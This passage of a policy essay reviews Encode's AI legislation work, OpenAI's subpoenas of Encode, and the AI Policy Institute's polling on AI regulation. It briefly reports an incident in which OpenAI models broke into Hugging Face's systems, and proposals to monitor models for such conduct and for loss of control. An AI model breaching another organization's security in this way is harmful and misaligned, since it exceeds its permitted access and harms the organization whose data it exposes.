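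In Congress, Encode worked with Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Sara Jacobs on a provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Encode describes as the first US law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. The provision makes it national policy that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards and that any launch needs a positive human action by the president. Encode also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

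### The OpenAI subpoenas

While working on SB 53, Encode also opposed OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a for-profit company. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, had sued to stop it. In early 2025 Encode filed an amicus brief (a submission from someone outside the case) supporting some of Musk's arguments. It also helped lead Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control.

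In August 2025, with SB 53 close to passing, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before publishing his full account on 10 October, because he did not want the dispute to distract from the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to anyone there.

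OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied the same day that a subpoena was a routine step when an outside group joined a lawsuit. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He added that deputies often deliver legal papers as a part-time job, and that the deputy in this case had phoned ahead.

Kwon also published the list of nine requests. Most concerned Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI. Three went further, asking for the names of all Encode's funders and the amounts they gave, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about the California transparency bill SB 53 or its possible effect on the company. Kwon said lawyers normally begin with broad requests and narrow them through negotiation. That could explain why the requests were so broad, but not why a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure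 required documents about SB 53.

The two sides also disagreed about whether OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Kwon said it had only offered comments on making the bill consistent with other standards. Calvin pointed to a letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a federal safety agreement or joined the European Union's code of practice. That change might have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from much of the law.

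Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin says OpenAI never answered Encode's objection, while Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges. By the time Kwon replied, the period for gathering evidence had closed. OpenAI's conversion went ahead later that month, after state attorneys general reviewed it. Encode says its campaign helped preserve the nonprofit's governance role and get more money for the OpenAI Foundation.

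Revanur took a milder line than Calvin. She said OpenAI had fallen well below the standards it should hold itself to, but that its concern about collusion was reasonable. When her interviewer suggested this looked like appeasement, she replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. OpenAI later backed the Illinois bill, including its outside audits, which the company had resisted in California. Revanur sees this as some vindication, though she doesn't claim Encode's restraint caused it. She gives more weight to pressure from OpenAI's employees and the failure of the company's earlier strategy.

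### Mowshowitz on the dispute

In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz rejected OpenAI's explanation and called its conduct "paranoid lawfare". He went through the nine requests in what he described as an amateur legal analysis, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5. He thought it fair to ask about donations from Musk, but he called the request about SB 53 the "smoking gun" and couldn't see why Kwon thought publishing the full list would help.

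Kwon found it suspicious that a safety group would side with Musk. Mowshowitz's best argument in reply is that safety groups had their own reasons to oppose the conversion, which he regarded as an enormous theft from OpenAI's nonprofit and bad for safety. He expected them to oppose it whoever else did, so Encode's brief could be explained without a hidden funder. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small watchdog campaigning about the restructuring, and demanded its records on the restructuring.

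OpenAI had some reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that two of the requests named. The institute is one of Encode's funders, and Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. But a gift that old, to another organization, is weak evidence that he was directing Encode. Mowshowitz shows convincingly that OpenAI asked for far more than it needed. It is harder to know whether anyone there meant to frighten Encode, or whether OpenAI's lawyers simply asked for everything they could think of.

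### SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, even though Encode had fought to make the law cover models inside companies. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company wanted the law extended to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

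The next month the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the existing law, SB 53, at least three times. In May OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

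OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its safety work. But according to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. If the Midas Project is right, SB 53 has given outsiders a way to catch a company breaking its own promises, though even the maximum fine would be small for OpenAI.

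### The warning about ideological capture

Mowshowitz rated his confidence in Encode as high and its funding need as medium in both 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 entry, he credited it with doing a lot on a "shoestring budget", including helping with SB 1047, and thought it had earned the chance to turn professional. But he warned of "ideological capture", arguing that youth organizations tend to drift towards left-wing causes and that Encode might end up working mostly on AI ethics. He liked that its people had not come through the usual existential-risk circles, and although he thought this made drift more likely, he still judged Encode "worth the risk".

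One reader had already answered him in the comments on Mowshowitz's 2024 post, writing that Encode Justice was "indeed concerned with AI x-risk" (existential risk). The reader gave no evidence, but by then Encode had co-sponsored a bill about mass casualties.

Encode's later work supports the reader's view. Catastrophic risk is central to SB 53, and Encode has since backed two more frontier AI laws and the nuclear weapons provision. It has also worked with conservatives, and President Trump signed both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the defense bill for fiscal 2026. Encode says it also won Senate report language that fiscal year favoring research on AI reliability and interpretability. Mowshowitz had reason to worry, since Revanur's first campaigns were about the kinds of harm he feared would take over Encode's agenda. She instead moved toward catastrophic risk, and Encode gave up the volunteer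 network that had made it a youth organization.

Encode's allies could still draw it away from work on catastrophic risk. It depends on groups that care most about children's safety or artists' rights, and they may want its help with bills it would not otherwise choose to work on. Revanur says Encode has firm internal limits, and that Calvin checks its partners' child-safety bills for threats to free speech. Even so, some of the money from a donor who cares only about catastrophic risk would probably go to other causes.

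## Daniel Colson and the AI Policy Institute

Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023 to persuade politicians that voters wanted them to regulate AI. He mainly offered legislators opinion polls, while the Center for AI Policy offered them a draft law and Encode offered them allies.

### Why he started with polls

Colson had co-founded Reserve, a company offering financial services in countries with high inflation, and CampusPA, a personal assistant company. He had also researched military strategy and catastrophic risk. The AI Policy Institute's launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, said that most people in AI either had a stake in advancing it or were academics, and that nobody was trying to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

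The institute planned to use polls to become a source that lawmakers and journalists consulted about AI. The polls would also give politicians a selfish reason to support slowing AI down, by showing them that most voters wanted this. According to the announcement, however, AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics" because it had not yet changed most people's lives very much. This is a serious problem for the plan, since a politician can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

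Colson said at the launch that dangerous AI development was not inevitable, because policymakers could decide "which AI experiments are worth the risks". He wanted a cautious approach with clear rules, and the institute promised to advocate for oversight of superintelligence. In January 2024, the institute's *New Poll* on candidates and AI quoted him calling the results "a wake-up call for elected officials". Voters were unsure which of the likely presidential nominees to trust on AI, and he saw this as a chance for the parties to work together.

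Colson has worked with both other groups. In March 2024 he discussed his polls on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, in the episode *Daniel Colson on the American Public's Perception of AI*. His institute also worked with Encode Justice on a California survey, reported in *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*.

### How the polls work

The polling firm YouGov ran the institute's first national survey in July 2023, questioning 1,001 voters online. The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, while 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% were mainly excited. About three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

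Other pollsters got different answers about slowing down. AI Impacts, a research group that compared their results, lists a Public First survey in which people could also choose to continue at about the same pace. In that survey, 33% chose to slow down and 39% chose the same pace.

The institute later ran its own surveys using web panels, whose members sign up to answer questions online. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters, supplied by the company Cint Exchange, on 10 and 11 June 2026. It gave some answers more weight than others so that the sample matched the electorate on gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

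It reported a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of at most about 3.1 points. The larger figure probably reflects the weighting, and is what a random sample of about 540 people would give. The margin covers only chance differences in who answers, not slanted questions or the possibility that people who join web panels think differently about technology from other people.

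The institute has also been careless with its numbers. The launch announcement gives the share of voters who think AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as both 83% and 86%. In November 2026 the institute's website still showed several undated results matching the 2023 poll, but gave the share who wanted slower development as 82% instead of 72%.

### Four polls on one bill

SB 1047 was Colson's first big chance to influence a particular law. In July 2024 the institute surveyed 1,000 California voters about the bill. According to the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), voters first read that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". They then read supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, followed by opponents' arguments that the bill would create needless red tape,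 push companies out of California and hit small and open source developers hardest.

The result was 59% in favor and 20% against. In the release announcing the result, the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll*, Colson said voters across the political spectrum "overwhelmingly back public policy that ensures AI safety". That fairly described responses to the broader questions, but only 44% of Republicans supported the bill itself.

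In early August the institute polled voters on changes to the bill that the AI company Anthropic wanted. The institute's *Poll* reported that 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state office, and 16% wanted to remove it. It also reported that 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Colson called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood, but few voters can have had a view on the Frontier Model Division before the poll. Legislators went against both majorities when they amended the bill later that month.

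The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, promoted a very different result. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, found 28% in favor and 46% against. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, then that "small startup companies" might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. The question included no argument for the bill and no mention of catastrophic harm.

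The Chamber told Garrison Lovely of The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language on penalties. But few small start-ups could afford to train a model expensive enough for the bill to cover. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that the Chamber's question was "really badly biased" and the institute's "much fairer".

Colson agreed to write a poll on SB 1047 with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill. The AI Policy Institute published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* and presented it as an answer to criticism of the institute's earlier polls, which had found wide support for the bill. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is sympathetic to the bill, instead describes the poll as supporters' response to the opponents' biased poll.

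The institute credited both men with the wording when it announced the result, but did not say how they negotiated it. Respondents read that the bill would require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance, create a state board and let the attorney general sue. This time they read the opponents' case first, which was that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons followed. This wording made a better case for Ball's side than the July question, in which opponents had accused supporters of "fear mongering".

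| Dates in 2024 | Pollster | Sample and margin | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | AI Policy Institute | 1,000, ±5.2 | 59% | 20% |
| 4–5 August | AI Policy Institute | 1,000, ±4.9 | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision (Rosenblatt's firm) | 1,005, ±3.1 | 28% | 46% |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute with Ball | 1,018, ±3.5 | 62% | 25% |

Supporters led by 37 points with the agreed wording, whereas opponents had led by 18 a month earlier with the Chamber's wording. Most of that 55-point difference probably came from the questions, since little else changed so much in a month. Supporters had led by 39 points in the institute's July poll, so giving Ball a say in the wording hardly changed the result. This is good evidence that Colson's wording had not created the majority.

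The bill's lead in the joint poll fell from 37 points to 15 as respondents read more about each side. After reading a fuller case from each side, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. After reading lists of prominent people and groups on each side, 48% chose the supporters and 33% the opponents. Some of the drop may have come from asking people whom they agreed with rather than whether they supported the bill, but many respondents' support clearly wasn't firm.

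The institute concluded that a "decisive majority" supported the bill. Its announcement included no comment from Ball, who had agreed on a fair question but had not committed himself to thinking the bill was good if it proved popular. Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks after the poll. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure. Whatever Newsom's reasons, the veto showed the limits of Colson's plan, since a lead in the polls had not made the bill politically damaging to reject.

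### Does the wording decide the answer?

In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote that some of the institute's earlier polls had worried him a little because their wording seemed slanted. He thought this would always be a concern with "a motivated pollster", but found the recent polls "reasonably close to neutral". By 2025 he considered the institute's polls as close to neutral as anyone could reasonably expect.

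The June 2026 survey only partly deserves that praise. The institute tried to meet the objection by asking about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It says its central questions included the counterargument, but the question that produced the 78% result, as worded in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), was less balanced than that. Respondents chose between leaving users responsible for all illegal activity and requiring safeguards to stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control. Neither option mentioned cost or delay. Likewise, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a "guaranteed 'off switch'", but the question included no argument against one.

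The 59% result came from a question about government testing for national security risks. Respondents read that testing might give the government too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. Oversight still won by 36 points. The proposals differed, so wording alone may not explain the gap, but the lower figure is a better guide to how voters respond when they hear the drawbacks.

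*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, criticizes another pollster, but its argument also applies to the institute. If a question sounds like a choice between helping workers and enriching corporations, most people will choose the workers, and ITIF argues that this reveals nothing about the policies they want. The institute's question about bioweapons has a similar fault.

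Surveys by others broadly support Colson's findings. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) aimed for neutral wording and still found that Americans disliked AI and AI companies. Several respondents complained that the survey favored the industry. Pollsters reported in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation. That confirms majority support in both parties, but the 12-point gap between them is wider than the five-point gap the institute found on mandatory standards.

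Some polls find less negative views of AI itself. In *What Do People Really Think About AI*, secondraven compared two surveys from 2025. Pew found that 50% of Americans were concerned and 10% excited, while Ipsos found that 42% thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% thought the reverse. Someone may expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry about it, so Colson's concern figures don't show that voters reject the technology.

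### Do voters care enough?

Critics also argue that people hold these opinions weakly and give them low priority, and that the polls mostly show that the public "does not like AI and it likes regulation", as Mowshowitz puts it. He accepts this but replies that someone still has to show it, check that it applies to a particular bill, refute people who claim the opposite and track how opinion changes.

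The institute's own results show that answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. In June 2026, 63% of respondents preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. The institute reasonably concludes that voters were rejecting the lack of rules more than asking for a ban. But an advocate could quote just one of these figures to claim that the public supports a ban, or that it opposes one.

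How much priority people give AI also depends on the question. In the AI Policy Institute's undated *AIPI Survey* of 1,053 people, 37% called AI regulation "extremely important", but respondents didn't have to rank it against other issues. When the magazine The Argument asked voters in mid-2026 for their top two issues, just 6% named AI. A quarter of voters thought AI could lead to human extinction but didn't name AI among their top two issues.

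It is therefore hard to show that AI has become much more important to voters since Colson started. Concern in the institute's polls was 62% in July 2023 and 56% in June 2026, but the two surveys used different panels and are hard to compare. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did find in March that views of AI had become more negative as more people used it. In the institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. All these polls came before the Hugging Face break-in in July, which may have changed some people's views.

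### Congress and crisis preparation

Mowshowitz also lists Mark Beall and Daniel Eth as involved in the institute but does not give their roles. Beall is president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, the institute's sister advocacy organization, which builds support for policies to prepare the United States for advanced AI.

In early 2026 the institute polled places where a few votes might decide the midterm elections, a sensible response to AI's low priority among voters. Its *New Polling* (2026) covered 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts and 3,969 in eight states. In both surveys 81% preferred safeguards to no regulation. Beall said this meant voters wanted "AI legislation now". One of the districts was New Jersey's seventh, the seat of Tom Kean Jr., whom the Center for AI Policy had endorsed. But a preference for safeguards doesn't show how many people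 would change their vote over AI, which a candidate would also need to know.

The June survey measured support for proposals then before Congress and the White House. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons, would protect AI company employees who report safety risks or lawbreaking to the government. Respondents supported it by 69% to 14% after reading that it might cause costly lawsuits and help employees leak company secrets. They also preferred required government review of advanced models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%.

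On preemption, 16% of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let them set their own rules and 50% would let them regulate until Congress passes a law. The institute combines the last two groups to say that 70% want states to keep some authority. But the 50% might accept a federal law that replaced state rules. Combining that 50% with the 16% gives 66% who might accept preemption once Congress had acted. The poll is strong evidence against blocking state laws without replacing them, but weak evidence against a bill that pairs preemption with federal standards.

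Mowshowitz says the institute also lobbies and prepares to respond to crises, but he gives no details. Preparing for crises would make sense because voters rank AI so low as an issue. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing The Argument's poll, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to them. If one came, the institute would have polls showing which rules the public had supported beforehand, much as Green-Lowe wanted to have a bill ready.

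### Mowshowitz's verdict

In 2025 Mowshowitz kept his high confidence in the institute and raised his rating of its funding need from medium to high. In 2024 he had written that without it "no one would be asking those questions", and in 2025 he changed "no one" to "few". The first version was too strong, since the Chamber of Commerce and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, had both commissioned polls on SB 1047. The poll with Ball is a better reason for his confidence, because few advocacy groups let an opponent help write their questions.

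In 2025 he added that polls help guard against "dumb interventions" the public might want. The June 2026 survey offers a possible example. When respondents chose between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative included safety rules and worker retraining, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% preferred to allow the data centers. A legislator who saw only the first result might support a ban that many voters would give up for better rules.
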